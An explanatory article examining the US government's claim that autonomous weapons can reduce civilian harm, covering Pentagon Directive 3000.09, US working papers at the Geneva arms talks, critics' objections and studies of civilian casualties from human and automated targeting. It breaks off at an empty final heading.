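# The US government's argument that autonomous weapons can reduce civilian harm

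## What is US policy on autonomous weapons?

The United States government holds that weapons that select and attack targets on their own can reduce harm to civilians in war. It made the argument most fully in 2018, in a working paper for UN arms talks in Geneva, and concluded that states should encourage the technology instead of stigmatising or banning it. The argument depends on the Pentagon's separate internal rules for building, testing and using such weapons, because a weapon that often hits the wrong target would not protect civilians.

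### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and advisory systems

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. A person still decides whether to switch the weapon on and where to send it. The definition also includes "operator-supervised" systems, in which a person monitors the weapon and can stop an attack but does not have to approve it.

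A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The weapon may still find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to impact. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, classifies fire-and-forget bombs as semi-autonomous, along with loitering munitions (armed drones that circle before striking) sent against a target that a person picked beforehand.

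The same loitering munition counts as autonomous if its crew sends it to find and destroy any tank of a certain model, because the Pentagon treats a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank, as a "specific target group". In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Paul Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, called this definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 revision. The classification still depends partly on how crews use a weapon. Certain homing munitions lock on to a target only after launch, but they count as semi-autonomous because crews follow tactics meant to keep everything but the chosen target out of the seeker's view. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, therefore describes some weapons as semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy.

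The directive does not cover decision-support software, which analyses data or recommends targets while a person decides whether to attack, because such software is not itself a weapon. In *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande say they think this boundary is out of date. They argue that software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to whole fleets of drones will soon do so without a human operator, and that the Pentagon should then treat the software as the autonomous weapon. Their proposal would not cover software that only advises. The distinction between advising and acting without an operator matters for evidence as well as regulation, because a strike that an officer approved on a program's advice is weak evidence of what an autonomous weapon would have done.

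### The law, the Geneva talks and three US documents

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, applies to all weapons. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, and the rule of precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to reduce that harm.

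Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The talks date from November 2013, a year after the Pentagon issued its first directive on them. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts has carried out this work. The group operates by consensus, so a single government can block an outcome. Delegates use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) and have long disputed what it covers.

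Three US documents recur in the debate, and they differ in authority. Directive 3000.09 binds the whole Department of Defense, from the armed services to commanders in the field, but it is departmental policy that the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress. The 2018 working paper is a non-binding diplomatic submission that sets out the US position for other governments. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that Congress created, advised against a ban in its 2021 final report, but its recommendations had no legal force.

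### What the directive requires

The Pentagon directive's stated purpose is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Failures can come from faulty software, confused operators, or enemy jamming and decoys.

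The directive's best-known sentence requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In the US view, the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Many people have assumed that it does, including some in the military. CSIS's 2022 paper *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called an officer "simply wrong" for believing that the policy required a human to authorise every engagement.

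The directive also does not ban any type of weapon. Lauren Kahn explained in Lawfare in March 2023 that it only sets out when a system with a certain degree of autonomy needs an extra level of review. The Pentagon gave the same account when it released the new text, according to Breaking Defense, a trade publication. A former official of the office that rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to picture a hidden stockpile of killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought autonomous weapons were prohibited.

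The policy instead builds in human judgment through limits on the weapon's design. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and geographic area that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. Its controls must make clear to trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A commander can meet all these requirements before launch, by choosing the weapon, area, duration and kind of target, and then make no further decision.

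US policy relies heavily on testing. Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must go through verification (whether it meets its specification) and validation (whether it works in its intended use), followed by trials in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour. For systems that use AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Changes made after the first operational trials require new tests, and the service that owns the weapon must keep monitoring for changes in its design or operating environment that would require more.

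### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

In addition to the testing, some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Before development, the officials check that the design permits appropriate human judgment, that test plans exist and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they check that tests and training have demonstrated what the plans called for and that a full legal review is complete.

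Four kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, and that fire only at objects such as missiles and aircraft;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing only at objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attack, against objects.

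The three officials review the remaining, more contentious weapons: those that search for targets without supervision, and any that would themselves select people to attack. US policy permits these weapons once the officials approve them.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Scharre calls this clause an escape from the entire approval process. The waiver is narrower than that may suggest, because it does not mention the part of the directive that contains the testing rules and the armed services' general duty to conduct legal reviews of these weapons.

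It is hard for outsiders to judge how strictly officials apply the review. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The publication reasoned that either no proposal had met the criteria in seven years or any that did had received a waiver. Asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

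The Pentagon presented the 2023 text as an update. An official news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core as unchanged. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributed the update to a decade of change in the department and the world, and to a routine requirement to reissue directives. A comparison with the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) mostly confirms that the core is unchanged, but several details differ.

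| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that systems work as anticipated | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases, or aboard the crewed platforms they defend | Also networked weapons sited elsewhere, and weapons defending uncrewed vehicles |
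| Modified weapons | No stated trigger for a new senior review | New review if algorithms, missions, settings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
| Loss of communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start selecting their own targets | No separate rule |
| Waiver | Three officials request it; it cannot cover the legal review | Any one of four officials may request it; no exception for the legal review |

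The new geographic limit makes the policy stricter. Scharre reads it to mean that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon unbounded in time and space. He also welcomes a new requirement that acquisition officials document why a weapon does not need senior review, which makes it harder for one to go unexamined. A new working group advises on such questions, and a flowchart sets out the steps.

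The wider exemptions loosen the policy. The old text exempted a supervised defensive weapon only if people were present at whatever it was protecting and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text drops that condition. The missing rule on lost communications is probably less alarming than it looks, because a weapon built to choose its own targets when the radio link fails has an autonomous mode, and any such mode takes it out of the 2023 text's semi-autonomous exemption.

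### Civilians in the directive

In the 2023 directive, the Department of Defense does not claim that autonomous weapons harm fewer bystanders than other weapons do, and the word "civilian" does not appear in the policy paragraphs or glossary. The nearest provision requires reviewers to verify, before development, that the weapon's design and intended use, taken together, account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". This requirement was new in 2023, and Scharre thought it important, since much of the worry about these weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target. The checks before fielding do not repeat it, although by then testers must have assessed the weapon's reliability in light of the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.

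The directive's standard is also absolute. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not require reviewers to ask whether the weapon would do better than a human crew or an existing missile, although the humanitarian argument depends on that comparison. The 2018 paper's claim therefore depends on the directive's safety conditions, but those conditions provide no evidence for it.

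### The critics and the drafters

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, reviewed the 2023 text with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and found it inadequate. Its main complaint is that it is unclear what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who decides. For weapons that go to senior review, the reviewing officials decide, but what counts as appropriate remains unclear. The group and many governments would prefer a stricter standard that requires meaningful human control. The group also noted that the Pentagon had deleted several uses of the word "control". A Pentagon official replied at a briefing that the deletions were for "technical accuracy", because the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment, and that appropriate human judgment was still required.

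Human Rights Watch also objects that the Pentagon may waive the review and that the policy still permits weapons that target people. Scharre concedes part of this in his annotations, though he did not write them as a reply to the organisation. He notes that officials no longer have to agree among themselves before one of them asks for a waiver, and he agrees that "sufficient confidence" is a softer requirement than "ensure". The softer wording may be more accurate, since no test programme can guarantee how software will behave against an inventive enemy.

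Another dispute concerns the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 version referred to force "resulting in damage to" unintended persons or objects, while the 2023 version refers to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the change leaves out indirect harm, such as the effects of wrecked infrastructure on civilians. The official replied that the aim was to broaden the term. The current definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, which partly addresses the concern, but it does not clearly cover harm that reaches civilians weeks later through a failed water supply.

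The hardest objection for the drafters to answer is that the directive applies only to the Department of Defense. It does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones, or police and border agencies. No departmental directive could cover them, which is why the group wants national legislation and a treaty.

### The position in December 2026

The January 2023 text is the latest published version of the directive, and it is under revision. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, and it is unclear whether an unpublished one exists. Unlike the directive, the memorandum makes a version of the humanitarian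 claim. It opens by saying that AI, adopted appropriately, can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", though this refers to military AI in general rather than autonomous weapons in particular.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn of the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked what would offset those risks if the new text shortened testing or reduced human judgment. By then, the Senate Armed Services Committee had moved to put the existing approach into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft defence bill would codify the review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require a way for humans to intervene, records of how systems select targets, and a repository of failures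 and near misses. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and would assign much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

Part of the background was a dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association called unprecedented coercive actions. These included blacklisting the company as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

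The Pentagon is reorganising to field uncrewed weapons in large numbers. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command does not yet exist, and Congress must authorise it. Vincent obtained a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo's mission statement refers to scalable, cost-effective uncrewed forces and to "winning the cost exchange",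 meaning that cheap drones should destroy expensive enemy weapons.

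## How are autonomous weapons supposed to spare civilians?

*Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) explains how autonomous weapons might protect civilians, which the directive does not. The six-page US working paper, written for the April 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts, lists five ways the technology could reduce risks to civilians. It gives examples of each, mostly from equipment that armed forces already used or were developing. The examples make a reasonable case that computers can make attacks more accurate and better informed, but few of them involve a machine that chooses its own target.

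### The premises

The argument starts from the fact that civilians can die even in a lawful attack. A commander may make an honest mistake about who is in a building, or may expect some civilian deaths and reasonably judge them proportionate. Better technology might therefore prevent some harm that obeying the law does not. The United States compared this with civilian uses of the same technologies, which can save lives by making surgery more accurate and car accidents rarer.

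It also said that "smart" weapons, which use computers and autonomous functions to apply force more precisely, "have been shown to reduce risks of harm to civilians". US officials cited no study for that statement, so their later examples have to support it.

The remaining premise is that armed forces have their own reasons to be careful. Indiscriminate fire wastes ammunition and can destroy things the attacker will later need. In Iraq, US commanders tried to limit damage to infrastructure under terrorist control so that rebuilding would be easier. Efficient choices often protect civilians too, but not always. Better sensors cost money, and a force that wants cheap drones in large numbers has a reason to leave them out.

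### Weapons that switch themselves off

A mine can kill a farmer years after the battle it was laid for. A mechanism that destroys or disables the mine after a set time removes that danger. Under a 1907 Hague convention, states should build naval mines and torpedoes that become harmless once they have served their purpose. Anti-aircraft guns often fire rounds that destroy themselves in flight, because shells that miss would otherwise fall back to the ground. US Army engineers have worked on a .50-calibre bullet that breaks apart after a certain distance.

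The United States then extended the idea to autonomous weapons, citing the directive's time limit on attacks. The limit is a sensible safeguard against a danger that autonomy itself creates. It makes an autonomous weapon safer than the same weapon without a time limit, but not necessarily safer than a weapon under an operator's control.

### Finding civilians and predicting damage

Civilians also die because attackers do not know they are there. US forces collect hours of surveillance video that analysts struggle to review. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses AI to pick out objects of interest so analysts can search more footage and spend their time on harder judgements. The United States reasoned that commanders would then know more about the civilians, hospitals and cultural property near a target. They could consider harm they would not otherwise have foreseen, put more places off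 limits, or require a senior officer's approval before an attack.

This works only if the software recognises signs of civilian life as well as the vehicles and fighters analysts are looking for, and commanders act on what it finds. Faster analysis also turns up more targets, so a force may carry out more strikes even if each one is better informed. US officials did not discuss this possibility.

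The United States returned to the reliability of such software a year later, in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019). The paper says that a commander's reliance on a machine's assessment should depend on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, what other evidence shows, and how urgent the decision is. An immediate strike would not be reasonable if the error rate is significant, the context contradicts the machine, and the decision is not urgent.

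Software can also predict what a weapon will do when it lands. According to the 2018 paper, US planners already used such software to estimate collateral damage, which cut the work from hours or days to minutes. More sophisticated models could predict more accurately who is present and how far the damage will spread. Planners still choose what to attack, but they could then compare more weapons, aim points and angles of attack to find one that puts fewer civilians at risk for the same military effect.

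### Fewer shots and smaller warheads

The fourth route is automated target identification, tracking, selection and engagement. It is the only one that explicitly includes the function debated in Geneva. The United States argued that these functions let weapons hit military targets more accurately, and that greater accuracy protects civilians because forces need fewer shots and can use less explosive in each one.

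A made-up example shows how much accuracy can matter. Suppose a commander wants a 90% chance of hitting a target at least once. If each shot independently hits with probability p, the chance of at least one hit from n shots is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A weapon that hits 5% of the time needs 45 shots to reach 90%. A weapon that hits 80% of the time needs two. If the commander fires all 45 shots, about 43 will miss on average and land somewhere else. With the more accurate weapon's two shots, an average of 0.4 will miss.

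The paper's historical example follows the same pattern. During the Vietnam War, US aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge, a supply route, with hundreds of sorties and bombs over seven years. A handful of newly developed laser-guided bombs then destroyed it.

Several modern weapons illustrate the same route:

- The AIM-120 AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, uses its own radar after launch to home in on the aircraft that the crew intends to hit.
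- The Small Diameter Bomb II, then under development, weighs about 200 pounds. It uses radar and an infrared sensor to search for, classify and rank targets, and its small warhead limits damage nearby.
- The CBU-105 is a cluster weapon whose submunitions use sensors to find tanks and armoured vehicles, instead of scattering unguided over an area.
- CROWS, a remotely operated gun mount for vehicles, tracks targets automatically and lets its crew program no-fire zones.

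The hit-probability calculation leaves out the chance that the commander has misidentified the target. If the commander has mistaken a wedding party for a militia, two shots from the accurate weapon have a 96% chance of hitting it at least once. Greater accuracy reduces the harm from missed shots but makes misidentifying a target more lethal.

Accuracy may also change how often forces attack. With the 45 shots that the inaccurate weapon needs for one target, the accurate weapon could attack 22. The United States had acknowledged part of this in a November 2017 working paper, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which shares its title with the Department of Defense directive. The paper said that smart weapons could allow attacks where "dumb" weapons would cause significant or excessive civilian casualties. US officials presented this as an additional option for commanders. Civilians are safer if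 the new attack replaces an artillery barrage, but not if the commander would otherwise have held fire.

### More time before shooting back

Soldiers under fire have little time to check for civilians before they respond. The United States suggested that machines could ease this pressure. Ground robots and remotely piloted aircraft can scout ahead of a patrol for ambushes and roadside bombs. With fewer soldiers exposed, a unit can more safely wait before firing. Sensors can show where an attack came from, so troops are less likely to shoot at the wrong place. One radar tracks mortar shells back to the weapon that fired them, and a system called Boomerang uses microphones to locate gunfire in less than a second.

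The paper's last example is C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx gun that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Armies commonly fire back at the place such attacks came from. If C-RAM stops the incoming rounds, commanders have more time to plan a precise response. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, a separate US paper from August 2018, notes that automated defences such as Phalanx hit projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

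Extra time helps civilians only if commanders use it to investigate. The sensors can also put civilians at risk, because a unit that locates a mortar within seconds can shoot back just as quickly, and the mortar may be beside a house.

### Which of these machines choose their own targets?

The paper's conclusion is about technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems, so it matters how many of its examples involve a machine choosing what to attack. The table sorts the main examples using the definitions and exclusions in the Department of Defense directive.

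| Example | What the automation does | Who or what selects the target | Position under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destructing mines | Destroys the mine after a set time | The mine reacts to whatever sets it off; the timer selects nothing | Excluded |
| Self-destructing bullets and shells | Destroys rounds in flight | Whoever or whatever aims the gun | Excluded, as unguided munitions |
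| Project Maven and damage estimates | Flags objects in video; predicts damage | A person | Excluded, as not weapons |
| Laser-guided bombs at Thanh Hoa | Steers towards a laser spot | A person | Excluded, as manually guided |
| AMRAAM | Homes in after launch | A person, before launch | Semi-autonomous |
| Small Diameter Bomb II | Searches for, classifies and ranks targets | Depends on how the crew uses it | Semi-autonomous or autonomous |
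| CBU-105 | Finds vehicles and attacks them | A person picks the area or formation; submunitions pick the vehicles | Semi-autonomous or autonomous |
| Scouting robots and fire-locating sensors | Observe and report | A person | Excluded if unarmed |
| C-RAM | Detects and shoots down projectiles | The machine | Autonomous |

C-RAM is the only clear case of a modern autonomous weapon in the table, and it fires at projectiles. The Small Diameter Bomb II and the CBU-105 are borderline. Tan illustrates why with a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator still selected the targets.

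Most of the other examples fall outside the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In November 2017, US diplomats submitted *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* to the expert group, which said that the directive did not cover mines, unguided munitions or laser-guided munitions. Five months later, they used all three to illustrate the humanitarian benefits of technology in this area.

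Part of the problem is that "select" has two meanings. In the 2018 paper, a homing missile's sensors identify the target that its operator intends to hit, and its computers then "select and engage that target", so selecting means finding something that a person has already chosen. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it usually means choosing what to attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), objects to autonomous weapons because sensor readings and a general target profile trigger the strike, so the user cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will hit. Better guidance does not address that objection, because a missile can land within a metre of its aim point even when the software has picked the wrong aim point.

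The paper therefore treats precision as if it were evidence for autonomy. C-RAM has both, but a laser-guided bomb is precise without being autonomous, and a simple mine reacts to its victims but isn't precise. At Thanh Hoa, people chose the bridge and good guidance helped the bombs hit it, so the example doesn't show how well a machine would choose a target.

### The US reply

The United States never claimed that all its examples were autonomous weapons. The paper's title refers to "emerging technologies in the area of" such weapons, a phrase from the expert group's full name that is broad enough to include guidance, sensors and software. In its 2017 paper on characteristics, the United States argued that the group did not need to define autonomous weapons. It warned that drafting a definition with a ban in mind would be premature, and that hasty judgements about new technology could discourage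 useful innovation.

On this view, autonomy belongs to particular functions of a weapon, and the law governs how people use those functions. US officials compared the sophistication of a weapon's software to the fuel in a rocket engine, saying that the law of war does not distinguish between solid and liquid fuel. The United States repeated in 2024 that a definition based on "levels" of autonomy or technical criteria could soon become obsolete.

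*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that common definitions of autonomous weapons, including those of the Pentagon, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, cover existing weapons such as the close-in guns that most navies use against missiles, missiles that home in on radar, certain anti-armour weapons and many loitering munitions. A ban based on such a definition could remove defences like C-RAM. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja, in *Balancing the lopsided debate*, add that the expert group has given little attention to the possible benefits of autonomous functions, which makes a settlement harder to reach.

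The reply is persuasive as a warning against careless drafting, but the 2018 argument still needs examples of weapons that people rely on to select and engage targets, because the United States itself identifies target selection as the central issue. In its 2017 paper, it described the most important question about autonomy as people's ability to rely on a weapon to do this. US diplomats described the question the same way in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) and again in 2024.

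### From expectation to proposed catalogue

The US government's claim grew more ambitious between 2017 and 2020. The 2017 working paper listed self-destruct mechanisms, better guidance, defensive systems, and smart grenade launchers that might let soldiers avoid calling in artillery or air strikes. It also said that future autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons were expected to cause less collateral damage than existing ones. The April 2018 paper added the uses of AI in intelligence and planning, and urged states to encourage such innovation.

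Suchman (2018), in *Unpriming the pump*, wrote that the United States had previously been cautious but now seemed to be moving towards actively promoting these weapons because of their promised precision, which critics had already disputed at earlier meetings. In August, the second US paper of 2018 argued that if a technology advances values such as the protection of civilians, developing or using it is likely to be more ethical than refraining. This argument supports autonomous weapons only if they do protect civilians.

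By 2020 the United States wanted the expert group to take up the five routes as its own work. Its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) proposed that the group begin a catalogue of ways to reduce risks to civilians, with the list from 2018 as a starting point. The proposal relied on a principle the group had already adopted, that states should consider how the technology could help them comply with IHL. A US statement from the same month, *Review of potential military applications of related technologies* (2020), was more confident, saying that past practice "demonstrates" that advances in autonomy can make weapons more precise and reduce the risk of civilian casualties. It cited slide presentations on C-RAM and on clearing naval mines as examples. Mine clearance, which the US paper *Autonomy in Mine Countermeasures* (2018) presents as protection from deadly, indiscriminate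 threats, is a real humanitarian use of autonomy, but its targets are mines.

US delegates were still making the argument at the 2025 talks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a civil-society record of the meetings, quotes them as saying that autonomous technologies can create smart weapons "with greater precision and less risk to civilians and civilian objects". It called such assumptions questionable after a decade of contrary arguments and data.

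### When machine selection could help

The United States made a better case for autonomous targeting in its 2019 paper because it distinguished between uses that the 2018 paper had treated together. A weapon may help hit a target that the operator has chosen, and the legal analysis is then almost the same as for a "dumb" weapon. It may supply information for the operator's decision. Or it may select and attack specific targets that the operator did not know about when switching it on, as an active protection system does when it shoots down an incoming missile.

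For this last use, US officials compared autonomous targeting with existing lawful methods. A commander who wants to stop enemy forces from entering an area can already lay a marked and monitored minefield or shell the approach with artillery. The officials argued that a new system that targeted enemy forces autonomously as they entered could be more discriminating than either. This argument concerns the machine's selection of targets itself, and it provides a baseline for judging the machine. It is also hypothetical, since the United States did not name a system that had done this.

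In 2017 the United States cautioned that its argument did not necessarily require states to use smart weapons whenever they had them. In 2019 it made a stronger legal claim, suggesting that using an autonomous system in place of a minefield or artillery "might even be regarded as an additional precaution that should be taken". It also listed benefits beyond the attack itself, saying that weapons could keep automatic logs for investigators, flag unusual uses for review, record where their ordnance failed to explode, and receive software updates that make them better at avoiding civilians.

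All this depends on whether the weapon can distinguish a target from a civilian. That is easiest when the target has a signature that civilian objects lack. In the August 2018 paper, US officials gave the example of weapons, used by many states, that detect the electromagnetic signals of enemy radar. An incoming shell is similarly distinctive. Writing about AI in general, Suchman argues that its successes in games such as Go required a tightly constrained environment and a goal that programmers could specify exactly.

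People are much harder to classify in this way. A fighter without a uniform may look the same to a sensor as the civilian next to him, and the difference may be what each intends to do. The United States itself observed in its April 2018 paper that commanders misidentify civilians as combatants particularly when armed groups hide among the population. The minefield comparison is therefore much more convincing for tanks on a mountain pass than for fighters in a town.

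## Does the evidence show less civilian harm?

The evidence does not show whether autonomous weapons reduce or increase civilian harm, because no public study appears to have made the necessary comparison. Research on recent wars establishes that soldiers often attack civilians by mistake, so a better method could save many lives. Most of the newer evidence concerns software that advises human commanders, and it mainly shows how armed forces have chosen to use that software.

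### What would count as proof

A fair test would compare the number of civilians killed or injured by autonomous weapons and by human-directed attacks for each military result, such as a destroyed missile launcher. Researchers would need to match the terrain, the enemy, the rules of engagement and the quality of the intelligence, or adjust for differences, because a weapon that attacks warships at sea will kill fewer civilians than infantry clearing a town, whether a person or a machine picks the targets.

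In a report on lethal autonomy, CNA (2018), a non-profit US research organisation, recommended that governments compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit civilians or friendly forces by mistake. CNA reasoned that a lower rate for autonomous weapons would strengthen the legal case for using them as a precaution.

CNA's report describes a study of US operations in Afghanistan that compared remotely piloted drones with manned aircraft. The rate of incidents with civilian casualties was ten times higher for drones, although many people had expected them to do better because they have high-resolution cameras and small, precise weapons. The study's analysts blamed a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information, and CNA added that confidence in the drones had led forces to accept inadequate targeting procedures. The result applies only to that period and setting, and a person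 controlled every drone. Even so, it is a good reason not to infer from a weapon's specifications that it will be safer for civilians.

A similar study of AI would need records of which strikes used it, and the US military may not keep them. In February 2024 US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official said that Project Maven's software had helped to identify them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, that night. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, quotes a military spokesperson who first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed al-Rawi was one of those the official had described.

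### How often people get it wrong

The best evidence for the US argument concerns human error. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In these cases the weapon usually hit its intended target, but the soldiers had mistaken civilians for fighters. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw four figures moving rocks on a ridge and what looked like a slung weapon. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the resulting attack killed one and wounded four.

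A strike in Uruzgan province in February 2010 shows how such mistakes build up. A Predator drone followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours while a US special forces team waited for an expected attack. Analysts watching the video reported that children were present. The drone's crew did not pass this on and described the convoy to the troops in more threatening terms than the analysts had. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women wear.

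Human judgment both caused that attack and cut it short. A machine might have relayed the analysts' warning accurately, but it might also have had no reason to stop when it detected bright clothing. The case is a better argument for sharing information than for removing the operator. Poor information also contributed to the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video played a role (Marguiles, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, 2025).

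People can also reduce these errors without new weapons. After a strike at Bala Balouk in 2009 killed at least 26 civilians, the international force in Afghanistan changed its procedures. Planners studied normal life in an area and placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery or bombs less. Civilian casualties from the force's own operations fell over time, and CNA found no apparent harm to the mission or the troops. To show that autonomous weapons save lives, a study would therefore have to compare them with well-run human operations as well as careless ones.

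### Where AI might help

CNA's later research looked for uses of AI that would address the causes of past mistakes. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* reports that the organisation traced more than 2,000 real incidents from 20 years of operations to 12 "pathways" to harm, at least one of which was present in every incident. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) examined how militaries could use AI to protect civilians, a question they thought the debate had neglected. CNA (2022) concluded that existing techniques could make harm less likely but not eliminate it.

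That conclusion is plausible, but the researchers reached it by matching known problems with possible tools, not by fielding the tools and counting casualties. Most of the proposals also concern work done before an attack. For example, CNA had suggested in 2018 that machine learning could help planners foresee indirect damage. An airstrike on a bridge in Raqqa, Syria, reportedly killed no civilians but cut the water main it carried, leaving an estimated 200,000 people without safe water. Software that warned planners about the pipe could have been valuable without choosing a target.

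In a further analysis of the 2,000 incidents, CNA (2024) grouped the causes into four kinds of failure: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, bias and false assumptions, and neglect of ways to reduce harm. Inaccurate weapons are not among the causes, which weakens the US paper's argument that precision protects civilians but supports the paper's argument for better information.

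### When automated weapons failed

On 2 April 2003 two US Navy jets were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad when they flew within range of a Patriot air-defence battalion. An early-warning aircraft had reported them as friendly. The Patriot system listed them as unknown, then misclassified the lead jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. The operator switched the launchers to operating mode without checking the track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later, killing the pilot. Ten days earlier another Patriot had shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two.

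CNA calls the Patriot's functions automated, not autonomous, although what the system did that day fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. CNA also lists air defence among the settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify, but warns that friendly aircraft are still at risk.

The two Patriot shootdowns are too few to give an error rate, however, and human crews made similar mistakes in the same campaign. On 23 March 2003, US pilots attacked Marines near Nasiriyah at least eight times after ground troops told them that no friendly forces were north of a bridge. At least ten Marines died. The Patriot cases show that automation can fail even against distinctive targets and that a supervisor may not catch the error in time, but they do not show that human gunners would have done better.

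In 2018, the United States cited the CBU-105 as an example of a weapon that protects civilians. Its submunitions are supposed to destroy or disable themselves if they find no vehicle to attack. The Saudi-led coalition had already used the weapon in Yemen, where Human Rights Watch investigators had found submunitions that failed to explode, some still attached to their canisters. Any that remained live could have killed civilians long after the attack. These findings concern the weapon's mechanics more than its choice of targets, and they do not establish how often it failed. But they show that the safety features, which were part of the humanitarian case for the weapon, did not always work in Yemen.

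### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

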